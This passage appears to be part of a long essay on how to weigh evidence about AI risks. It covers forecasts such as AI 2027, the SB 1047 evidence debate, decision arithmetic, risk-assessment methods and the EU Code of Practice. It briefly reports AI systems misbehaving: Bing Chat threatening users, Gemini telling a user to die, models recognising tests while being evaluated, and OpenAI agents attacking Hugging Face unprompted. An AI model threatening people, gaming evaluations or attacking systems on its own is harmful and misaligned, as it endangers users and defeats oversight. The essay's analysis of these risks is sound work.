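- It predicted no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample but isn't sure that it counts, because users had partly provoked it.

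A forecaster can be right about a technology but wrong about the harm it causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author also worked on the scenario, praises the 2021 forecast for getting almost everything right, but lists a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda among the exceptions. Capable text generators did arrive, but their arrival didn't determine how people would use them or how that use would affect others. The AI Incident Database does contain such cases, and GPT-4o classified 59 of its 869 incidents under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Those records show that the harm occurs, but they don't show the rise that Kokotajlo predicted.

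Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed hypotheses can be valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. A grader who counts only correct statements will therefore favor "AI will cause some serious incidents" over a claim that names the system, the victim and the year. The hospital studies have the same bias, because a broad entry matches more incidents.

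Some claims can't be graded yet. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong. This is slightly overstated, because a test can catch a model cheating before anyone is hurt. However, passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognised that it was being tested.

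### When a foreseen risk has not happened

Fröhling and colleagues' agents generated a warning that mass dependence on companion chatbots would burden health services around the world. If nobody has recorded such a burden three years from now, the lack of records will not show whether the warning was a false alarm or far-sighted.

Three years without a harm barely help to distinguish a forecast that puts its risk at 5 per cent a year from one that puts it at 1 per cent. The chance of three such years is 86 per cent under the first forecast and 97 per cent under the second, so someone who initially found the two equally credible should afterwards give the first a probability of 47 per cent. After 30 years without the harm, that probability would be 22 per cent. (This assumes that the annual risk stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that changes so quickly.) Three years without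 the harm would almost refute a forecast of 90 per cent a year. A forecast with no stated likelihood or date can't be refuted in this way, which is a weakness.

There may be no recorded harm after a warning for several reasons. The burden may not have had time to build up, or it may exist without any health service having linked it to chatbots. Someone may have acted on the warning, for example by making the chatbot encourage users to see their friends. The warning may also have been wrong.

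Near misses can help show whether a foreseen harm didn't occur because it was prevented or because the forecast was wrong. At the cancer centre, doctors twice asked for treatment outside the normal rules, and a second doctor, whose agreement the rules required, refused. Those reports show that the danger was real and that the safeguard stopped it. This evidence is scarcer for AI because the AI Incident Database usually leaves out near misses. A company could record them by counting the replies a filter blocks as dangerous and checking a sample to see whether the filter was right.

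Forecasters can also be judged on many risks at once. If a forecaster gives each of 100 separate risks a 5 per cent chance of occurring next year, about five should occur. If none do, the estimates were probably too high, and if 20 do, they were too low. This test requires descriptions clear enough for people to agree on what has happened, and many risks that are common enough to occur within a few years, so it won't work for a catastrophe that might happen once a century.

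For a risk like that, a forecaster can at least make predictions about the earlier steps. For health services, she might predict that by 2028 at least a tenth of patients referred for loneliness will say they talk to a chatbot every day. If the figure is 1 per cent, the first step of her scenario has failed, and she should consider the later steps less likely. If it is 15 per cent, her prediction was right, but she still has no evidence that chatbots led to the referrals.

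## How much evidence to require before acting on a risk

Suppose a health ministry has one team to work on companion chatbots. Doctors have told the ministry about several patients who fell ill after a company changed its model. Researchers have warned that mass dependence on chatbots could one day overburden health services, though nobody has recorded such a burden. The team could write rules about model changes this year or work on the larger danger of mass dependence.

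There are good reasons to start with the patients. The team can't do everything, and it knows what a rule on model changes would have to prevent. The patients can also explain what would have helped them. Many people feel that a government owes more to these patients than to victims who may never exist, but that feeling is a poor guide by itself, because anyone the health service fails in 2035 will be just as real.

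Forecasts are also harder to refute than reports, especially when they have no date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI Snake Oil*, saying that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this view to dispute it. A lack of data doesn't support a low estimate either, and people can sometimes refute a speculative risk by reasoning alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, gives the example of Manhattan Project scientists who feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and ruled it out by theoretical analysis.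 The ministry has no comparable theory of how chatbots affect health services.

Precautions can also do harm. If the ministry banned all model changes, companies would have to keep faulty models in use. Shah and colleagues say that premature rules often backfire, and cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. This example is weaker support than it seems, because the American deregulation of 1978 freed fares and routes but left the safety rules in place.

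### What the call for evidence asks for

The best-known statement of this position came from the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and wrote that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, said the subtext of such remarks was that catastrophic risks should be left alone until more is known.

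That month 17 researchers published a more moderate text, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They warn that major laws may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks. They ask for a "high evidentiary standard", but only for "highly committal" policy, and they define neither phrase. They want researchers to study extreme risks alongside scams and discrimination. They also want an early-warning system soon, because they expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future.

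They also propose what is probably the most useful idea in the text, a blueprint that would state in advance which policy should follow from which discovery. For the ministry, one entry might require companies to limit how hard companion chatbots press users to keep chatting if a trial shows that heavy users see their friends half as often. Officials who disagree about the likely result could still agree on the entry, and nobody could demand stronger evidence afterwards.

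Bommasani, Arora and colleagues recommend studying *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says governments should make no new kinds of rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. But marginal risk can be very hard to measure. The laboratory trial with novices described earlier tried to measure it, but its main result was inconclusive and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. A legislature that followed Casado's advice could therefore wait a very long time before making any new kinds of rules.

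People who call for evidence can dismiss a documented harm as easily as a forecast one if they decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. For example, Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser whom Casper and colleagues also quote, said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. But discrimination and toxic content made up more than a quarter of the 869 recorded incidents in the previous section's comparison.

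### How a high bar can keep evidence from appearing

Casper and colleagues mainly reply that the available evidence depends on who looked for it and who chose to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid putting risks in writing. One guide for businesses warns that an engineer's email to his supervisor about a possible design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. A product manager who heeded this warning would mention the grieving users only in conversation, and a regulator who asked for evidence two years later would find none in the files.

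Some harms are easier to measure than others. A tester can count open insults about an ethnic group more easily than subtle differences in how a model describes people in that group. Casper and colleagues write that AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men from a handful of countries, who may not think to test for caste prejudice.

A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, by the method behind the rule of three.

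Casper and colleagues' most pointed criticism is about money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Five of the 17 researchers who called for a high evidentiary standard had company ties that their text didn't disclose. They included a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI firms. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which authors. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also print three pleas for more evidence, one about tobacco in 1965, one about the climate in 1990 and one about SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The pleas are strikingly similar, but people who are right that the evidence is thin would use the same words.

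Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on chatbots that declare their love would be substantive. A duty to tell the ministry about every user who goes into hospital after a model change would be process. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to pass process rules straight away, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of these at least in part, while Britain and Canada had adopted one each.

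Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly making a company register "practically negligible". That seems fair for registration, but an outside risk assessment costs far more. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that appeals for more evidence don't settle how much evaluation a regulator can legally justify demanding. Casper and colleagues reply to objections about the burden by saying that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. That reply doesn't cover a companion company with twelve employees, which has made no such promise.

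The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also want incident reporting and more transparency, and say that a registry might help. Casper and colleagues object that this proposal gives regulators no definite role. In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani published a paper in *Science*, with all the same co-authors and three new ones, that does give regulators a definite role. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy can help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging companies to let outsiders test models before release. He also acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

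### Evidence from models and history

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars to advise California on what to do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. They remark that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

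A good example of modelling comes from the oil industry. A later study put the accuracy of ExxonMobil researchers' global warming projections at 63 to 83 per cent, yet the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. A government with those projections could have acted before it observed most of the damage. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and they funded a campaign to create doubt about the harm. Evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was strong by the 1950s, but the first American regulation came in 1966 and required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous".

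In both industries, companies hid or disputed existing evidence. The cases therefore support disclosure and outside checks, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend, more than they support acting on a forecast that nobody has been able to check. None of the main cases is about a predicted harm that never arrived, so they also can't show how often warnings turn out to be false. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco firms.

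Models also vary in quality. Predictions about nuclear weapons and the climate rest on physics that scientists have tested for generations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues concede that AI has no such foundation, which is why they accept a wider range of evidence. The ministry can reasonably accept a simulation of how dependence on chatbots might spread as evidence, but should give it less weight than a climate model.

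### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns technologies becoming harder to control over time, the evidence dilemma can arise even when a technology stays easy to change, because people may be hurt while the government is still studying the risk.

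In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that early action can entrench measures that don't work, or cause harm itself. They set out what researchers know and where the gaps are, but recommend no policies and offer no general rule for when to act. They concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, where they think the dilemma is sharpest, and leave out several subjects that the first edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. They consider the evidence robust for some of the remaining risks, including harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence for dangers from future capabilities consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

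Bengio and colleagues report that companion chatbots have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. The burden on health services, however, is still only a forecast.

### One decision in numbers

The choice between acting and waiting depends on a few quantities. Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and has a 5 per cent chance of being real, meaning that it will happen unless someone prevents it. A precaution would prevent it completely but cause a loss of 20. A test would always show correctly whether the harm is real but cause a loss of 2.

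Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and acting now costs 20. A government that tests first pays for the test, runs the risk that a real harm arrives before the result, and buys the precaution only if the harm is real. If a real harm has a 10 per cent chance of arriving during the test, the expected cost is

2 + (0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000) + (0.05 × 20) = 2 + 5 + 1 = 8

so testing first is the cheapest choice. (The government buys the precaution even if the harm has already arrived once, to stop it from happening again.) If the chance of arrival is 50 per cent, testing first costs 2 + 25 + 1 = 28, and acting now is better. The two cost the same when that chance is 34 per cent.

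Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest as in the first row.

| Change | Do nothing | Act now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10% chance of arrival during the test) | 50 | 20 | **8** |
| 50% chance of arrival during the test | 50 | **20** | 28 |
| 20% chance that the harm is real | 200 | **20** | 26 |
| 0.1% chance that the harm is real | **1** | 20 | 2.1 |
| Precaution costs 100 | 50 | 100 | **12** |
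| Harm costs 100,000 | 5,000 | **20** | 503 |
| Test misses half of real harms | 50 | **20** | 30 |

Most of the disagreement is about these inputs. Lofgren and her colleagues thought the harms SB 1047 addressed were hypothetical and worried about American competitiveness. Those objections correspond to a low chance that the harm is real and an expensive precaution, which both weaken the case for acting now. Casper and colleagues mainly dispute the test. If the people who run it have reasons to overlook problems, it may do no better than the test in the last row. If nobody has to run it, a government that says it is waiting for evidence is doing nothing, at a cost of 50. Process rules are meant to ensure that someone runs the test.

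Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 5 per cent estimate altogether. But if the other inputs stay as in the first row, testing first is the best choice whenever the chance that the harm is real is between about 0.2 and 15 per cent. People who disagree widely about that chance can therefore still agree to pay for the test, as long as it is cheap and the harm is unlikely to arrive soon.

The calculation assumes that the precaution works. Bengio and colleagues doubt that early measures would, and a precaution that prevented less than 40 per cent of the harm would be worse than doing nothing. The calculation also assumes that the test is harmless, but OpenAI's test in July 2026 was not. The main texts on both sides of this debate were written before that attack, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's position.

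A government can also take a temporary measure while it waits. Suppose the measure costs 4 and blocks 80 per cent of the harm that would arrive during the test. Even with a 50 per cent chance of arrival, testing first would cost 4 + 2 + 5 + 1 = 12, which is less than both 20 and 28. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach called adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, and revise their controls as they learn more. For the ministry, the temporary measure might be a rule that companies keep an old model running for six months after they replace it.

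### Which risks Google DeepMind defers

Shah and colleagues' recommendations fit this arithmetic. For most risks they recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which a developer releases a system in stages, watches for problems, and then adds measures to address those it has seen. They reject this strategy for severe harm, meaning an event that would significantly harm humanity. The row with a harm of 100,000 shows why, since the expected loss from waiting is 503 instead of 20, even though the chance that the harm arrives during the test is still only 10 per cent.

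Yet they also defer work on some severe risks, those that would need a capability they can't see emerging from current methods. They argue that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how the dangerous capability works, and that safeguards designed too early may prove unworkable or unnecessary. They also expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps as long as developers increase computing power and research effort gradually, so a deferred risk should become visible before it does damage. Their approach therefore assumes that the harm is unlikely to arrive before the evidence. They accept that progress may speed up, and say that safety research would then have to keep pace.

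One risk that Shah and colleagues defer is goal drift, in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change and its safety training no longer holds. They judged in 2025 that AI systems were still far too poor at this kind of learning, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. This score removes one reason for deferring the question, though it doesn't show that goal drift is now likely. Shah and colleagues say that developers must keep monitoring this ability. Deferral is safe only if somebody does so and can reopen the decision.

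### Who sets the bar, and whose testimony counts

Shah and colleagues write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. But the company still decides which risks its researchers will defer, and outsiders can object only if it publishes its reasons, as it did in this paper.

Governments also affect how much evidence is needed to act on a risk when they decide who has to prove what. If evidence about a chatbot is scarce, the company can launch it when critics have to show that it is harmful, but must wait when the company has to show that it is safe. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, found that industry had disproportionate weight among contributors to the committees, and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. The study contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which puts the burden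 of proof on those who promote a technology.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on AI submitted to US federal agencies about proposed rules. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues note that companies can also exert influence in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. They also suspect that industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, but low citation counts don't show why companies make those calls.

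People who write about their own lives usually cite nothing. Tran and colleagues excluded comments of less than two pages from their analysis because earlier research had found that these seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 of the 13,698 comments, and individuals had written about 80 per cent of those removed. The choice suits a study of citations, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that personal stories can be evidence too. But regulators may also give short personal comments little weight. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a mother's half-page account of her son and his chatbot would not contain.

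Policy fields differ in the evidence they accept. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that health policy may rely on randomised trials, while economic policy may rely on forecasts. A letter such as the mother's, like an incident record, is poor evidence of how common a harm is, but it can still change a decision.

Suppose the ministry gives a 5 per cent chance that model changes seriously harm attached users, and then receives four letters from families. It judges that the chance of receiving such letters would be 80 per cent if the harm were real and 20 per cent if it were not, since some families will blame a chatbot for an illness with other causes. The odds rise from 5 to 95 to 20 to 95, a probability of about 17 per cent. With the costs in the first row of the table, testing first would then cost about 23, so the ministry should act now. If its rules allow it to consider only published research,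 the probability stays at 5 per cent and it goes on testing. Another official might think such letters almost as likely if the harm were not real, in which case the probability would hardly change, but he would have to read the letters to judge that.

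## Using scenarios, tests and incident records together

A company can use scenarios, test results and user reports to correct one another. Its staff write a scenario, break it into steps and, for each step, find something observable that would look different if the step were more or less likely. They test or monitor for these signs, add the results to the scenario, and revise it if the results or any incidents contradict it.

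### One fraud, step by step

Suppose the companion company is about to replace its model, and 100,000 users are attached to a character that will change. (Everything in this example is invented.) An employee writes a scenario in which a fraudster collects messages users posted online, uses them to make a freely available language model imitate the old character, and offers users their companion back for $300. The staff divide the fraud into four steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier steps have happened.

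| Step | First estimate | Observable sign | After a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster reaches an attached user | 10% | Offers in user forums | 10% |
| The user takes the copy for the old character | 20% | A trial with volunteers | 60% |
| The user agrees to pay | 10% | Questions to support staff about paid restoration | 10% |
| The payment goes through | 50% | Card companies' fraud figures | 50% |
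| All four | 0.1% | Reports of fraud | 0.3% |

The fraud succeeds only if all four steps happen, so the staff multiply the estimates:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001

That is 100 victims among 100,000 users, and a loss of $30,000.

Tripling any one estimate triples the total, so the staff should test the step they know least about. If card companies' figures put the last step between 40 and 60 per cent, measuring it perfectly would change the total by at most a fifth. But the staff's guesses of the chance that a copy would fool anyone range from 5 to 80 per cent, a sixteenfold difference.

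The company therefore builds a copy from posted messages and lets 200 volunteers talk to it. Of these, 120 mistake it for the original, so the estimate for that step rises from 20 to 60 per cent and the expected number of victims from 100 to 300. The 95 per cent interval for the step is roughly 53 to 67 per cent, but it covers only sampling error. It does not account for the possibility that volunteers in a trial are more or less suspicious than users who get a message outside one.

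The new result may also change the estimate for a later step, the 10 per cent chance that a user fooled by the copy would pay. If the copy had fooled only a fifth of users, they would probably have been the most trusting. A copy that fools 60 per cent also fools more cautious people, who may hesitate to pay. If 6 per cent of those fooled pay instead of 10, the expected number of victims is 180.

In the month after the model change, 12 users report that someone cheated them. Nine of them never met a copy, but had paid a website for a nonexistent "backup" of their old character. The staff had not thought of this, so they add a second branch to the scenario. They estimate that the website reaches 5 per cent of attached users, that 4 per cent of those try to pay, and that half the payments go through. This adds 100 victims, bringing the total to 280. If one victim in 20 complains, 12 reports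 suggest about 240 victims, close to the revised estimate.

The mix of frauds reported doesn't match the mix expected, though. The website accounts for 100 of the 280 expected victims, so the company should have received about four reports of it, not nine. Perhaps few fraudsters built copies, or perhaps the victims of a good copy don't complain because they think they have their companion back. More reports of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, so the company needs other evidence, such as forum posts from users delighted to have found the old character again.

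### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure of this kind, adapted from one that engineers use for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. Assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions it can take, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They use these scenarios to choose tests, then use the results to calibrate the scenarios. To assess whether a system could gain access to sensitive information, for example, they work out how an attack might proceed and then measure how often real attempts succeed. They also record their evidence and assumptions, because Wisakanto and colleagues think many current assessments test selectively and leave their assumptions unstated.

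An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers. An AI model doesn't divide into parts like these, and it may fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis, so Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

Bands reflect uncertainty better than single figures, but they can hide a useful result. If a band runs from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the companion fraud stays inside it even when the number of victims triples. A company could use the band to compare the fraud with other risks, and keep the estimates for each step to see what has changed.

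### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into such scenarios concerns cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) start from a complaint about developers' usual practice, which is to test whether a model has reached a set level of capability and add safeguards if it has. Nobody measures the harm, so nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it. The researchers instead estimate

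yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They break the chance of success into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attackers' tactics. They estimate the harm without AI, and then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws in software.

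Asking experts took a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 and recruited nine, who estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. This could require 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, and the experts gave a second round of estimates after discussing the first. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'.

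The language model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such errors compound when the factors are multiplied together. If three factors are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total harm were much higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

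The study can't show whether the experts or the language model came closer to the truth, because nobody has data on how much harm attackers do with AI systems at each benchmark score. Both made visible mistakes. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline provided, gave a figure a third as large. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, although it had been told that such a system could also solve the easier ones.

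With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven scenarios and below it in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Those two estimates were lower partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. When a baseline includes a small chance of enormous damage, leaving out that chance lowers the average, so some of the apparent fall comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

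They also looked for the main factor behind each increase by comparing logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. For example, if attempts double and the chance of success rises by half, harm triples, and the extra attempts account for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63 per cent, of the rise. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios.

The weakest step in these models is inferring from benchmark scores how much AI helps with a crime. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest estimated increase with current AI, yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can manipulate people. The phishing estimates therefore depend on a judgement about what a model's skill at hacking puzzles implies about its ability to deceive strangers in writing. That judgement needs checking, because strong benchmark scores in the biology trial were a poor guide to what novices achieved. Still, a critic of these models can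 point to the exact number he disputes, which he couldn't do if they only described the risk of phishing as "high".

### Matching old incidents to new products

Incident records can help a team earlier, while it is still writing the scenario, if it can find the right ones. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built *RiskLens* for this purpose. It holds 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. A user describes a product, and the system ranks past incidents by how much the product's makers could learn from them. It compares the wording of the descriptions and eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. It then generates scenarios in which a similar failure happens to the user's own product.

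A useful match can come from a different kind of product. For a digital wallet, the system recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simpler method that compared only wording picked a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's picture generator.

To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared each method's top five recommendations for 50 products. RiskLens won 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 per cent. The language model GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and it had also produced the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens's ranking. This favours RiskLens, because its competitor was not trained on those ratings.

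A human check gives some reassurance. One researcher judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgements, which matched GPT-4o's in 86 per cent of cases. Even if every disagreement had gone against RiskLens, its win rate would still be about 72 per cent, assuming the sample was typical. But the two researchers had also built the system, and they checked only which incident looked more relevant. The study didn't address whether the recommended failure later occurred in any product.

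Twenty-one people familiar with AI, mostly graduate students and researchers, then used the system to assess a product. They complained that it ignored matters such as vulnerable groups, national law and existing safeguards. One pointed out that a privacy incident may not apply to a company whose users have given informed consent. Tang and colleagues turned these comments into 13 more criteria for comparison and retrained the ranking. The new version won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4 per cent) with the simpler method.

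The five-point rise could come from a change in the criteria. GPT-4o judged the second contest by new ones, also drawn from the participants' comments, and the new version never competed directly with the old one. Some of the participants' concerns also had little effect on the ranking. Of the 21 features, vulnerable groups ranked 15th by weight and country ranked 19th.

Participants rated their own risk assessments higher on all 11 measures after using RiskLens. But there was no control group, and anyone who spends up to two hours thinking about a product's risks will probably prefer their later plan anyway. A more convincing account of the benefit came from one participant who began with a "gut feeling" and could afterwards use the sources to justify a rating.

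### Incident reports that change a hazard analysis

A German radiotherapy department went further and used incident reports to update its list of possible failures. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) began with 23 ways treatment could go wrong, which staff had identified through failure mode and effects analysis. They put these on reporting screens as buttons, with one more button for anything new. When a report fitted no existing entry, a safety officer worked backwards from the event to the failures that could have contributed to it. Staff from several professions then met to review the proposed entries.

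Over 15 months, staff sent in 304 reports, 133 of which concerned the analysis. Of these, 91 matched 11 of the original failures, and the other 42 led to 16 new ones, which brought the list from 23 to 39. In one new entry, a clerk mistypes a date of birth, fails to find a returning patient's file and creates a second one. In another, a deep-learning tool that the department used for research outlines bleeding as a tumour. The new failures scored about as high for risk as the old ones, so the reports didn't just add minor failures, although the same department assigned both sets of scores.

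The reports were much less useful for estimating how often things go wrong. Of the 91 matching reports, 68 were about a single failure, the missing or incorrect outline of an organ, and the other 23 were spread across ten failures. Kornek and colleagues could raise the frequency rating of one failure but had no grounds to change the other 22. They had decided in advance never to lower a rating for lack of reports, since staff may not report everything, so the twelve original failures with no reports stayed on the list with their ratings unchanged.

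The companion company could copy most of this. It could show users a button for each known risk and one for "something else", and have a named employee turn each unmatched report into a step or branch of a scenario. However, the hospital had an advantage because its reporters were trained staff who worked in the process and received weekly reminders for the first three months, while a user who has just lost $300 to a fraudster has had no such training.

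### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has built a similar loop into its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary but is the default way for providers to show that they comply with duties in the AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2025. Based on the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement of those duties started a year later.

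The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies its safety and security chapter only to providers of models with systemic risk, in the legal sense given earlier, and not to the systems that others build on those models. If the companion company rents its model from a larger developer, the chapter binds the developer at most. Providers who sign commit to the following.

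- *Identification.* They follow a structured process to identify the systemic risks that could stem from the model.
- *Scenarios.* They develop scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. The commitments, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, treat this as part of identification.
- *Testing and modelling.* They evaluate the model and model each risk. The Code treats evaluations as integral to the whole life of the model, and it often requires methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.
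- *Monitoring.* They keep watching the model after release. Monitoring and risk modelling are supposed to inform each other, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
- *Outside input.* They bring in independent external evaluators, though the Code allows exemptions.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers go through this process before they release a model in the EU and before any significant update, and repeat it until every identified risk is acceptable. This is quite close to the procedure in the fraud example. However, the condition applies only to identified risks. If the structured process misses a risk, the provider has no scenario or planned test for it and has to hope that monitoring will reveal it.

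METR (2025) has published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code. In it, the developer identifies risks, analyses them, and then decides whether they are acceptable. Murray and colleagues describe the typical developer's framework as starting later in this process, with a capability threshold and the safeguards that crossing it would trigger.

In the fraud case, a developer using a threshold framework might ask whether its model had become dangerously persuasive and stop if the answer was no. Under the Code, a developer that had identified such fraud as a systemic risk would have to write down how it could happen, and might then notice that the fraudster needs only a modest model and a lot of posted messages. But METR's document is a template with some sections left as placeholders, so it shows what a company could promise and isn't evidence of what any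 company does.

### How combinations fail

A team that already has a test tends to write scenarios to suit it. Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk depend more on what researchers can measure than on which scenarios matter most. Suppose the companion company owns a benchmark for phishing emails. Its staff may rewrite the second step of the fraud as "the model writes a convincing email" because they can score that, which would leave the copied character out of the analysis. They can guard against this by writing all the steps before they choose any tests, and by keeping steps without a test in the table, marked as judgements.

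Incident records can draw attention away from rare risks in a similar way, because new reports arrive every week and a catastrophe that has never happened produces no reports. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". Both systems described above are open to it. RiskLens can recommend only incidents that have already occurred, and Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past. All nine of their scenarios begin with a human attacker, which is reasonable in a study of misuse, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

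Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the time of day and the wind. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write disaster scenarios in similar detail and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each, over many rounds. The groups should stay independent so that the writers don't leave out disasters the underwriters would find hard to price. Detail should also reduce exaggerated fears, because an implausible disaster looks less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen. The case for it rests on a mathematical model, and the proposal's practical value will depend on whether underwriters can make reliable estimates for events with no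 precedent.

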